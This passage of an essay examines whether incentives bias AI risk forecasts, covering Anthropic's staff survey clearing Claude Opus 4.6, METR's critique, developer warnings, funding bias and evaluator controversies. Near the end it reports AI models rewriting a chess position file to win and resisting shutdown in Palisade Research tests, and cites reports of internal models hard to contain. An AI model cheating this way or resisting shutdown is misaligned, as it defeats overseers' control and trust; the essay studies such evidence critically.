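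*Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts* (Frankel and Schreger, 2016) also uses forecasts by private economists, who had no obligation to meet the deficit limit, to check whether governments could have forecast better. The private economists readily predicted breaches of the limit and were usually right. Greece was the most flagrant case of official optimism. In 2000 its government forecast a deficit below 2% of GDP for the next year, below 1% for the year after, and then a surplus. The actual deficits were 4 to 5%, and the government went on issuing similar forecasts for a decade.

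The bias can also run towards pessimism. Canada overestimated its deficits from 1994 to 2004, and Frankel and Schreger suggest this may have reduced the risk of missing its balanced-budget target.

If AI developers behave like these banks and governments, their threshold determinations should be least reliable when a result is close to a threshold that would be costly to cross and the staff have room for judgement. Review by a supervisor may not remove the problem. The direction of any bias is harder to predict for developers, because a developer can profit from announcing a powerful model, whereas a bank gains little by overstating the risk of its loans. The bias would also be harder to measure. Economists found the banks' bias by averaging over thousands of loans with known outcomes, but a developer makes only a handful of threshold determinations a year, and later events won't show whether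 most of them were right.

### How Anthropic cleared Claude Opus 4.6

The best-documented case of a developer judging whether its own model met a threshold is that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The company's framework then contained an earlier version of the AI research threshold, which a model would meet if it could do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic had automated tests meant to rule this out with little effort, since a model that failed them clearly couldn't do the job.

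Tests could no longer rule out that Opus 4.6 had crossed the capability threshold. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the model reached or nearly reached the top of the scale on most of one set of AI research tasks. On another set it scored 0.613, when only a score below 0.6 would have ruled the threshold out. These results did not show that the model had crossed it, because the tasks were well defined, unlike a researcher's job. A model can pass every test and still be unable to organise a week of its own work. With the tests inconclusive, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of its staff.

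Anthropic had done something similar for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5. In November 2025, it surveyed 18 of the model's heaviest users among its staff, and none thought the model could fully automate an entry-level research or engineering job. The pass mark was lenient, because the survey counted towards ruling out the threshold if a majority thought the model could not do the job and a majority put its effect on their productivity below threefold. The model could still have passed if a quarter of those surveyed had said it could replace a junior colleague, which would have been a worrying result.

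For Opus 4.6, the company surveyed 16 technical staff and deliberately included people from general research channels and infrastructure teams to make the sample more representative. This probably made the survey better at measuring average usefulness, but it may have made it worse at ruling out a dangerous ability. Heavy users are more likely to have found out what a model can do at its best, so the choice of respondents affects how much of the model's ability the survey captures. The staff also based their judgments partly on versions before the final one.

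The main question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the software around a model that gives it instructions, memory and access to other programs). Eleven of the 16 thought this was unlikely, three thought it was likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

Anthropic contacted the five who had not said "unlikely". It had some reason to do so, because several had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with a yes, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. The company concluded that the five had either judged an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic then wrote in its *Risk Report* that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, and it rated the risk of a catastrophe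 from automated research as very low.

### What METR objected to

METR, the testing nonprofit, reviewed this part of the report under terms that let Anthropic veto publication. METR (2026) published the original review's summary on 8 May and objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one, because one of the five employees had never directly said that the threshold was unmet. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". That may well be true, but it is Anthropic's interpretation, not the employee's answer. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people gave the model less than a 50% chance after follow-up and one did not directly answer.

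METR expected Anthropic to correct this and dropped the objection from the updated version of its review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Most of its other objections remain. The most damaging is that the lowest probability an employee could choose was "unlikely", defined as under 50%. If all 16 employees had privately thought there was a 40% chance that the model could replace a junior researcher within three months, Anthropic could have reported exactly the same result, even though a 40% chance of crossing a danger threshold is not a very low risk. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1% or letting people write in any percentage.

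The wording might also have influenced the answers. The survey's title referred to ASL-4, the company's name for its next level of safeguards, and staff read at the start that their answers would be a main input into ruling that level in or out. The table containing the crucial question had a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR rated both the framing and the small sample as minor problems. But a sample of 16 people can miss a minority opinion. If one in ten of the wider staff thought the model qualified, a random sample of that size would include none of them about 19% of the time (0.9¹⁶).

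Following up on only the worrying answers can bias a survey even if nobody applies any pressure. Suppose that 4 of 16 employees really think a model qualifies, 12 do not, and a quarter of each group misreads the question and gives the wrong answer. Six people will say yes, three who mean it and three who misread. If the company talks only to those six, it will correctly remove the three mistaken answers and report three yeses, but it will miss the fourth employee who thinks the model qualifies and said no by mistake. Talking to all 16 would have produced the right figure of four.

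METR also worried about pressure, since an employee may find it harder to give an alarming answer in a direct conversation than on a form. It had no reason to think Anthropic had pushed anybody hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh described Anthropic as "marking their own homework" and saw clear potential for groupthink and social pressure.

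METR also doubted that staff can judge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial, it had found that experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI tools but believed afterwards that the tools had made them 20% faster. If Anthropic's staff overestimated AI's help in the same way, the survey would have made Opus 4.6 look closer to the threshold than it was, whereas the other flaws would have made it look further away. These criticisms are good reasons to distrust the survey, but they do not show that it was biased in one direction overall.

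METR's last major objection was that a survey question about replacing junior staff would not detect one dangerous possibility, which is that AI might speed up research enormously without replacing any particular researcher. Progress could still become dangerously fast if models did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analysed the results, while people chose only the overall direction.

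METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, largely because of outside evidence. METR had tested the model itself, and the public had used it for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's original report alone. That evidence was weak, and outsiders could check Anthropic's conclusion only because the model was already public. They would have no record of public use for a model that a developer used only internally.

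### Did Anthropic have a reason to want this answer?

The comparison with banks depends on how much more Anthropic would have had to do if Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, and formally it was little. Anthropic would have needed a standard of security that it already applied, and a written argument that the model was unlikely to pursue harmful goals of its own. In November 2025 it had promised to write such an argument for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. It said this would avoid difficult judgements about borderline cases. A bank in that position would have to hold the same capital whatever risk it reported.

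Announcing that a model had crossed a threshold might still have alarmed customers or legislators, so Anthropic had some stake in the outcome. The people who made the decision also had an interest in the company. For Opus 4.5, one internal team tested the model, another criticised the findings, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. Anthropic consulted outside experts, but none of them had a vote.

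Anthropic's handling of biological risk is a contrast, because crossing a capability threshold did impose new burdens on the company. In a trial before Claude Opus 4's release in May 2025, participants spent two days planning how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with the model's help scored 63% on average, and those with only the internet scored 25%. This uplift of about 2.5 times was below the company's threshold of 2.8, and every participant's plan contained critical failures. A company trying to avoid the new burdens could have stopped there and concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold.

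But the 63% had a margin of error of 13 points, and a score of 70% would have reached the threshold. Anthropic was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for stronger safeguards, so it applied them. It treated the weaker Claude Sonnet 4, with an uplift of 1.7, as safe without them.

In May 2025 Anthropic accepted a burdensome obligation although the model's result was below its threshold. In February 2026 it declined to declare a crossing that would have added almost no burden, although the model had scored above the cutoff for ruling one out. The formal burden of a crossing doesn't explain these decisions. Two cases are far too few to show that the company is unbiased, and a reputation for caution has commercial value, as Amodei acknowledges. But the two cases suggest that Anthropic's determinations may not always be biased in the direction a bank's would be.

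### From "very low" to a declared crossing

Anthropic's second risk report, published on 14 August 2026, raised its risk rating for automated research from very low to low. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes the rating as staying at low, but with noticeably less conviction. The confusion is understandable, since in February Anthropic had used "low for the time being" when discussing capabilities and "very low" for the overall risk.

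The evidence had also changed. Webull reports that by August Claude was writing a large majority of the code merged into Anthropic's main codebases. That month Anthropic addressed the speed of research directly, which partly answers METR's complaint about the survey question. It judged that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would otherwise have been. It was less confident in this judgment than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

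Outsiders also had less to go on than in February. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Months of public use had helped to persuade METR about Opus 4.6, but the public could not have used this model. Anthropic's risk report also covered events only up to 15 July. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* adds that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's board, could have requested an external review but had not. METR reviewed the section on automated research anyway, with the borderline result described earlier.

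By 10 November, Anthropic had told the stock-market regulator that it had met the AI research threshold. This doesn't show that its February rating of the risk as very low was biased, because that rating covered only Opus 4.6 and weaker models, and much better ones had since appeared. Anthropic had also written in the Opus 4.6 system card that it expected, with high probability, that models in the near future could cross the threshold it was then using. That forecast was arguably more useful than the determination published with it.

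### Public warnings and what followed

Developers also make public forecasts to legislators, customers and the press, and some are specific enough to compare with later events. One of the best known is in Amodei's written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023. He warned of a substantial risk that within two to three years AI would fill in the missing steps of biological weapons production and enable many more people to carry out large attacks.

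OpenAI has issued several warnings using the terms of its safety framework. It rates a model "High" in biology if the model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, and "High" in cybersecurity if it could remove existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating them from start to finish. OpenAI predicted High models in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (June 2025) and described its preparations for them in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (December 2025). The results are in the system cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex, two products that can carry out long tasks on a computer.

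| Date | Warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text-writing model, for fear of misuse | OpenAI released it that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse |
| July 2023 | Amodei warned of AI-enabled biological attacks within two to three years | In May 2025 Anthropic applied stronger biological safeguards to Claude Opus 4, unable to rule out that it needed them |
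| February 2025 | Anthropic saw a substantial probability that its next model would need those safeguards | The same decision, three months later |
| June 2025 | OpenAI expected its coming models to reach High in biology | In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High, as a precaution |
| December 2025 | OpenAI planned as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity | In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, as a precaution |
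| February 2026 | Anthropic thought it very likely that models would soon be able to do an entry-level researcher's job | In November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had met the AI research threshold, which by then had a different definition |

Apart from GPT-2, every warning in the table seems to have come true, most of them within months. But in each of these cases the developer that issued the warning also declared the outcome. When OpenAI predicted in June that its models would soon be High and then classified one as High in July, it had mainly predicted its own decision. It had probably seen early versions of the model by June, which makes the warning useful to anybody who needed to prepare but poor evidence of forecasting skill.

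The standard of proof also differs between the two columns. The warnings are about what models will be able to do, but most of the outcomes mean only that the developer could not rule out that a model had the ability. OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and it expressed a similar reservation about GPT-5.3-Codex and cyberattacks. Treating a doubtful case as crossing a threshold is sensible if the aim is to protect people. It also makes almost any warning of an imminent crossing come true, because developers become unable to rule out an ability before a model has it.

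Amodei's testimony illustrates the difference. Anthropic applied its safeguards 22 months later, slightly before the predicted period began, which supports his view that the ability was approaching. But he had warned of many more people becoming able to carry out large attacks, and in Anthropic's own trial every plan written with the help of Claude Opus 4 would have failed. Whether that warning was right is still unsettled, and it may remain so if the safeguards work, because they would prevent the attacks that would show they were needed.

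Developers also report on whether their safeguards are working. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes Anthropic's admission, in its August risk report, that classifiers introduced in May 2025 to block help with biological weapons did not run on its human-feedback platforms until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. In February the company had rated this category of risk "very low but not negligible" without knowing about the gap. Nothing suggests that Anthropic hid the gap, and disclosing it was against the company's interest. But an outsider who trusted the May 2025 announcement would have been partly mistaken for eleven months.

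The table also leaves out warnings that attracted little attention and any that developers considered but never published, so a success rate calculated from it would be unreliable.

### Marketing, regulatory capture or sincere alarm

Some critics think developers issue these warnings because they profit from them. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear-mongering to pursue regulatory capture, in which companies get rules written to suit themselves at the public's expense. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning research team, had argued two years earlier that large technology companies were promoting fears of human extinction to hold back competition from freely available models.

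Regulation could plausibly favour large AI developers over smaller ones. Risk assessments, audits and security cost roughly the same whether a developer has a thousand customers or a hundred million, so requiring them burdens small companies more. Licences can keep competitors out of the market. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed to the Senate that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability. Altman may have been sincere, but OpenAI would have been among the companies best placed to get a licence.

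Amodei's reply to Sacks relied on the details of SB 53, a Californian law on safety disclosures by frontier developers, which Anthropic had supported. The law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million from its main duties, and a company trying to crush start-ups would be unlikely to back that exemption. This is a good answer about start-ups, but it does not cover large rivals, which may have done less of the required work already. Critics can also point to the leaked draft bill that would have overridden state laws.

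Another reply is that people at AI developers were worried about AI before they had money at stake. In 2016, five years before Anthropic existed, Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on how AI systems could cause accidents. Many other safety researchers were also worried before they joined developers. This is the selection effect again, and it counts against the idea that they invented their fears for profit. But they seldom recorded at the time which year they expected a model to cross a particular threshold, so holding shares in a developer could still affect the dates they forecast.

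OpenAI's lobbying does not neatly fit the charge that it wanted strict rules to burden its rivals. *Time* magazine reported in June 2023 that the company had pressed European officials to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act while Altman was publicly calling for regulation. A company seeking strict rules would be unlikely to ask for looser ones. However, a company that shaped its statements to serve its interests might well tell the public one thing and officials another. The simplest explanation may be that OpenAI wanted regulation in general but objected to many of the requirements it would have faced.

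The accusation that warnings are advertising is harder to test, because a warning about a powerful model advertises its power whatever the motive. A warning is more credible if the developer then restricts the model in ways that could lose it business, such as blocking some paying customers' requests or making them wait for approval, than if it sells the model to everybody without restriction. By that standard, Anthropic's biological warnings look more like sincere belief than marketing, although the cost of the restrictions is modest for a company of its size.

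### Forecasts for regulators and investors

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, calls for forecasts of this kind from developers. The code is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Signatories whose models could pose large-scale risks must define tiers of risk based mainly on what their models can do, including at least one tier that their models have not yet reached. They must then estimate when they reasonably expect to have a model beyond the highest tier reached so far. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

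This improves on speeches and interviews, since the developer has to commit to an estimate and give reasons. But the developer probably has an interest in giving a late date, because an early one would lead the regulator to expect stronger safeguards soon and to ask why they aren't ready. The duty to estimate comes with no rule for scoring the estimates, so the penalty for error in the earlier formula is small. Developers send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office but have to publish only a summary, and only where that would help to assess or reduce the risks, so outsiders may never see the dates.

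The AI Office also could not easily copy the method of Plosser and Santos, who could compare banks because several had rated the same borrower. Each developer predicts when its own models will reach tiers that it has defined itself. If one developer says 2027 and another says 2029, the second may be biased, or it may be further behind or have set its tier higher. The code allows developers to draw on surveys and joint forecasts with other companies. If several developers also predicted when *any* company would reach one common threshold, the AI Office could compare their estimates.

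Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. US law makes a company liable for false or misleading statements in its share prospectus, so it has more to lose from careless claims there than in a blog post. But investors usually sue over dangers a company left out and rarely over ones it exaggerated, so lawyers tend to list every conceivable risk. A warning in a prospectus is therefore weak evidence that the company expects the event soon. The company's account of what it will build is more revealing. On Mowshowitz's reading, described earlier, Anthropic's plan depends on AI that improves itself, which would make little sense if its management privately thought such AI was decades away.

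Four weeks later, on 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. According to Axios, both companies had models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

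Employees' private remarks to each other are useful evidence because employees know things outsiders don't and have less reason to exaggerate among themselves. If staff are much more alarmed than their company's publications suggest, either the company is playing down the danger or its official process takes longer than employees do to form a view. But "many" is imprecise, and people who talk to journalists may be more worried than colleagues who don't. The companies did not flatly deny the concern. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold models back. Six days after the report, Anthropic announced the six-week delay.

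## Advocates and testers, and whether funding bends their forecasts

Critics accuse campaigners and testing organisations of profiting from fear, as Sacks accused Anthropic of doing. A group that fights a danger raises money from people who are afraid of it. If its researchers concluded that no model would help anybody build a weapon for thirty years, donors would find something more urgent to fund, staff would leave and journalists would stop calling. This can affect what the public hears even if nobody lies. Suppose twenty groups study the danger honestly, and half conclude that it is near and half that it is distant. The groups that think it is near will attract grants and grow, while the others will shrink or move to other topics. After a few years, most experts on the danger will work for groups that think it is near.

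Two features of the field make the charge more serious. One foundation, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), has paid for much of the work on catastrophic risks from AI, so groups that seem to agree independently often share a donor. Some of the evidence is also secret, because publishing details of how a model could help terrorists might help them. Outsiders can't check that evidence, so they have to trust the people they suspect of bias.

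### The "timelines scam"

In 2019 Jessica Taylor, who had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in an essay called *The AI Timelines Scam* that social and financial pressures push estimates of when human-level AI will arrive towards early dates. Taylor's examples came from earlier technology projects. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram predicted a simulated human brain within ten years. The resulting Human Brain Project won more than a billion euros from the European Union but did not produce a simulated brain. In the 1980s a Japanese government project to build intelligent computers frightened American researchers and officials into starting their own programmes. Some American computer scientists later admitted privately that colleagues had exaggerated the Japanese threat to get government money.

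Taylor also objected to secrecy. If an organisation expects human-level AI within 20 years but says its reasons are too dangerous to publish, nobody can check its claim. Taylor mainly had motivated reasoning in mind rather than conscious lying, and the blogger Scott Alexander complained that "scam", the word in the essay's title, was the wrong word for it.

Alexander mainly objected that somebody could write an equally convincing essay about pressures towards late dates. Another commenter described one such pressure, saying that funding for AI had collapsed more than once after inflated promises, and that researchers who remembered this regarded late dates as the respectable scientific view. Taylor replied that an essay on the opposite bias would have been weaker, and that showing one set of pressures is useful even if others exist. Alexander suggested asking AI researchers which opinions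 they would be uncomfortable expressing. If many more of them were hiding early dates than late ones, the social pressure would be towards late dates, whatever the funding incentives.

One commenter returned to the essay six years later and admitted that they had badly underestimated AI's practical importance, and that the people promoting AI in 2019 had been right about the direction, "whatever their incentives". This doesn't refute Taylor's account of the pressures, but anyone who had pushed their forecast to a later date because the optimists had a motive would have made it less accurate.

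### Experiments without a comparison group

In *Propaganda or Science*, the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn (2023) made a narrower, easier-to-check charge about *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The paper argued that some models would be too dangerous to release for anyone to download. 1a3orn followed up every source it cited on biological weapons.

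Much of the evidence traced back to one experiment. Students without scientific training asked several chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic, and the chatbots suggested pathogens and possible ways to obtain them. The experiment had no control group using a search engine, so it could not measure uplift. A follow-up study, which used an openly available model and included some people with biology degrees, also lacked this control group.

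1a3orn complained that the chatbot experiments would have looked just as alarming if the chatbots had added nothing. Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4 did include a group that used only the internet. Without that group, readers might have credited the model with everything the participants got right.

1a3orn then looked at who had funded the research. Two of the first experiment's authors worked at SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that had received about $1.4 million from Open Philanthropy. The Centre for the Governance of AI had received at least $5 million, and the person who wrote another cited paper had a $77,000 grant. 1a3orn offered two explanations. Open Philanthropy might have sincerely wanted to know whether the models were dangerous and funded experiments that, through an oversight, could not answer the question. Or it might have wanted research to cite in support of a policy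 it already favoured.

One of the follow-up study's authors conceded that a search-engine group, which the team had considered and decided against, would have made the study much more rigorous. The author still defended the paper's main point, which was about future models, and others who replied to *Propaganda or Science* pointed out that the policy paper explicitly did not claim that existing models were too risky. 1a3orn admitted paying too little attention to this distinction, but thought the paper also blurred it by discussing distant future models when describing the danger and the present when recommending action.

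The replies about funding were stronger. An employee of another organisation funded by Open Philanthropy could recall the funder requesting only one project in a year and a half. Open Philanthropy had also supported the Future of Humanity Institute, where a researcher wrote the paper that 1a3orn cited as evidence *against* the danger. The employee suspected that researchers worried about AI were choosing questions that interested them, without prompting from the funder. That would still bias the literature, but changing the funder would not fix it.

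A SecureBio employee added that some biosecurity researchers had been persuaded partly by evidence they thought too dangerous to publish, and admitted that this makes mistakes hard to correct. 1a3orn replied that an organisation asking for laws on the basis of secret evidence should be beyond reproach in the evidence it does show, and should pay trusted critics to work with it.

So the flaw in the experiments is real, but there is little evidence that funding caused it. Later work also counts against the suspicion that only a badly designed study could produce an alarming answer. Zhang (2026) worked with colleagues from organisations including SecureBio on *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, which included an internet-only group. Across eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity, novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as novices without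 them. They also outperformed experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets where a comparison was possible.

### What happens when one side hires the expert

American courts provide better evidence that a client can influence a professional's judgement. Some states can confine sex offenders in a hospital after their prison sentences end if they seem likely to reoffend. Prosecution and defence each hire psychologists to assess the risk, and the assessments often differ in the direction that favours the side that hired them. This alone doesn't show that being hired by one side changed the psychologists' judgement, because lawyers look for experts who already lean their way.

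To separate the two, Murrie, Boccaccini, Guarnera and colleagues deceived 108 practising forensic psychologists and psychiatrists about who had hired them (*Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, 2013). The experts received two days of free training in exchange for agreeing to score real case files later, for about $400. When they returned, each spent 15 minutes with a lawyer who claimed to represent either the prosecution or the defence. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*, the lawyer made slightly slanted but realistic remarks and hinted that more paid work might follow. The experts then all scored the same offenders. Only four of the 108 guessed that it was an experiment.

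The experts used two standard tools. One, a psychopathy checklist scored out of 40, requires considerable judgement. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that experts who thought they were working for the prosecution scored the three main offenders about three points higher on it than those who thought they were working for the defence. The researchers also paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as might happen in a trial. In 29% of pairs, the prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points higher, which should happen by chance in fewer than 3% of pairs. The other tool requires less judgement, and it showed a smaller gap.

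More experienced experts were no less biased. When the researchers sent the experts the results, they tended to think that other kinds of expert were vulnerable, and those in public service blamed private practitioners. But the association's press release, *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, notes that some experts showed no bias.

The gap is about twice as wide in real cases. Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training for Field Reliability Challenges* reports average scores of about 24 from the prosecution's experts and 18 from the defence's for the same offenders. Selection could account for some of the difference. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 forensic psychologists which side they would work for in death-penalty cases. Most would work for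 either, none would work only for the prosecution, and 9% would work only for the defence. That 9% opposed the death penalty more strongly, on average, than those who would work for either side. If hiring explains three of the six points in real trials, selection might explain the rest, though this split is rough because the two gaps come from different offenders and experts.

AI testing resembles this work more closely than the mock lawsuits and debates described earlier, because the experts were professionals applying standard tools for pay. Their bias was larger where the tool left more to judgement. Likewise, a grader judging whether a weapon plan is feasible has more room for bias than a computer marking multiple-choice answers. AI testers also choose how to present their scores, such as whether to report a model's success on one attempt or in the best of ten. Evaluators of offenders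 make a similar choice, and Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* describes those who worked for the prosecution as more likely to favour quoting ten-year reoffending rates and rates from high-risk groups, which make an offender look more dangerous.

However, the forensic experts knew which answer their client wanted. A nonprofit AI tester may work with a developer that would prefer a reassuring result and rely on donors who would find an alarming one more useful. The experiment doesn't show which would have more influence. A court also hears from both sides' experts, while a dangerous-capability test may get no second opinion.

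### What sponsorship does to drug trials

Researchers have studied the effect of funding most thoroughly in medicine. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) combined 75 papers that compared studies funded by drug and device manufacturers with studies funded in other ways. The manufacturer-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 60% of the other studies found that a drug worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 76% of the manufacturer-funded studies did.

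Cochrane also found that the manufacturers' studies were no worse designed by the usual standards, and that they more often kept patients and doctors properly unaware of who was getting which treatment. So the advantage must come from something the standard checks miss. A company might test its drug against a weak alternative, or measure the outcome most likely to improve. It might also pay for trials of drugs it already has good reason to think will work, which would raise the success rate without biasing the trials. But that wouldn't explain why, as Cochrane also found, the conclusions of the manufacturers' studies matched their own results less often.

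Partial independence from industry funding may reduce bias. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 industry-funded trials. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and in 80% of those that also had other funders. Publishing a trial's full protocol, its detailed plan, made no clear difference.

For AI, this evidence applies most directly to developers, which sell the product they are testing. A charity worried about AI has a view to defend but no product, so its influence could be weaker or work differently. With either sponsor, an experiment can be careful and honest and still favour the sponsor because of the question the researchers chose. The chatbot experiments that 1a3orn criticised had this weakness, and a reviewer who checked only whether the chatbots' answers were recorded correctly would have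 missed it.

### Results that did not suit the people who published them

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) published a reassuring result in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, which groups like theirs would seldom do if funding determined what they find. Most of them work at Active Site, a research organisation that studies whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology. In a randomised trial, novices with AI models were not significantly more likely to complete a series of laboratory tasks than novices with only the internet. The paper also describes later analyses that lean towards some benefit, but the researchers had registered their plan in advance, so readers can see which test was supposed to settle the question. A null result harms such an organisation less than it might seem to, because newer models always give a reason for another trial, but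 a clear finding of danger would have brought it more attention.

METR agreed that the risk from automated research by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but a few months later it thought Anthropic's newer models might already have crossed the threshold. A tester that always wanted to alarm people, or always wanted to please developers, would be unlikely to reach both judgements.

The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. At the time, co-author Eli Lifland gave 2031 as his median date for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all mental work. He moved this to 2033 in July 2025, partly because the group had corrected its forecasting model, and to 2035 in November. Publishing later dates so soon after a famous scenario set in 2027 invites mockery, but it also reduces the embarrassment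 if the scenario's events don't happen that year.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) has since moved its authors' medians for AI at the level of top experts about a year and a half earlier, mainly because AI had improved at programming faster than they expected. That would put Lifland's median at around mid-2033, still later than his original 2031. For an earlier milestone, at which a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones, Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030 and Daniel Kokotajlo's from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier still and estimates that events have gone 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*.

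These revisions make strategic reporting less likely, but motivated reasoning could still affect the numbers that go into the model. The authors admit that they may have unconsciously chosen numbers that confirmed their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing. Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because three methods of predicting the programming milestone gave nearly the same date. But he chose the inputs for all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if three people had worked separately.

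One of the three methods also relies on people with another stake, Anthropic's staff. It extrapolates how much AI speeds up programming at AI companies, using surveys in which the staff put the speed-up at 1.25 times and, seven months later, at 4 times. The authors think the staff probably exaggerate, but argue that this matters little for the rate of growth unless the exaggeration is getting worse, because a constant exaggeration affects the start and end of the trend equally. That is reasonable, but the staff's enthusiasm for AI tools may well have grown as the tools improved, which could have made the exaggeration worse.

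Readers can also make these forecasts seem more alarming than they are. The dates now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. Anyone who quotes them as plain predictions therefore gives an earlier date than the authors would if they allowed for a slowdown.

### Tests designed to catch bad behaviour

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how AI models might escape human control, has run experiments that critics consider slanted. In one, models had to beat a chess program too strong for them, and some cheated by rewriting the file that recorded the position of the pieces. In others, some models resisted being shut down. A critic in an online discussion argued that one could roughly guess Palisade's results by asking what evidence might support its views.

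One of Palisade's researchers replied that having a view in advance is different from deciding the result in advance. Scientists who suspected that cigarettes caused cancer wanted to prove it, and their findings were predictable, but what mattered was whether they used sound methods and reported contrary results. The researcher said that Palisade publishes its code and full transcripts, and that its staff don't consider current models dangerous in the way they most fear. The staff had expected some models to rewrite the chess file but could not predict which, and some models tried methods nobody had thought of.

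This is a good defence of the experiments as evidence that models *can* behave in these ways. To show that, it makes sense to create a situation in which cheating is the only way to win, just as a test for dangerous knowledge should try hard to draw it out. But the results are little evidence of how often models cheat in ordinary use. If a campaigner quotes the cheating rate from an unwinnable game as though it were typical, the campaigner introduces the bias. Publishing the transcripts helps, because a sceptic can see how artificial the situation was. It helps less if researchers write only about the situations in which models misbehaved, because readers then can't see the situations in which they didn't.

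### Epoch AI's commercial ties

Epoch AI, a research organisation that is neither a developer nor a campaign group, produces some of the most widely used data on AI progress. Its links to the AI industry have caused two controversies.

In November 2024 Epoch introduced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult unpublished mathematics problems for testing AI. The following month OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch disclosed OpenAI's funding of the benchmark only after this announcement. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions, and had agreed only verbally not to train on them. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing it earlier and admitted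 that Epoch should have negotiated harder to be open with contributors.

When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10%, well below the 25% OpenAI had reported in December. None of this shows that OpenAI cheated. Among other explanations, Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power, better scaffolding or a different selection of problems. The public model was also not identical to the one OpenAI had tested. Whatever caused the difference, it matters to forecasters, because a rise from 2% to 25% in a few months suggests much earlier dates than a rise from 2% to 10%. That Epoch published a score so much lower than its funder's is evidence in its favour, although it did so after the criticism.

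In the same month, Besiroglu and two colleagues, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, announced Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work and sells tools for training AI to do it. Critics objected that donors had supported Epoch partly out of concern about AI's risks, and that some of its leading researchers were now speeding AI up. The announcement also raised the question of whether business plans had biased the researchers' earlier forecasts, since a researcher may consider starting a company long before announcing it.

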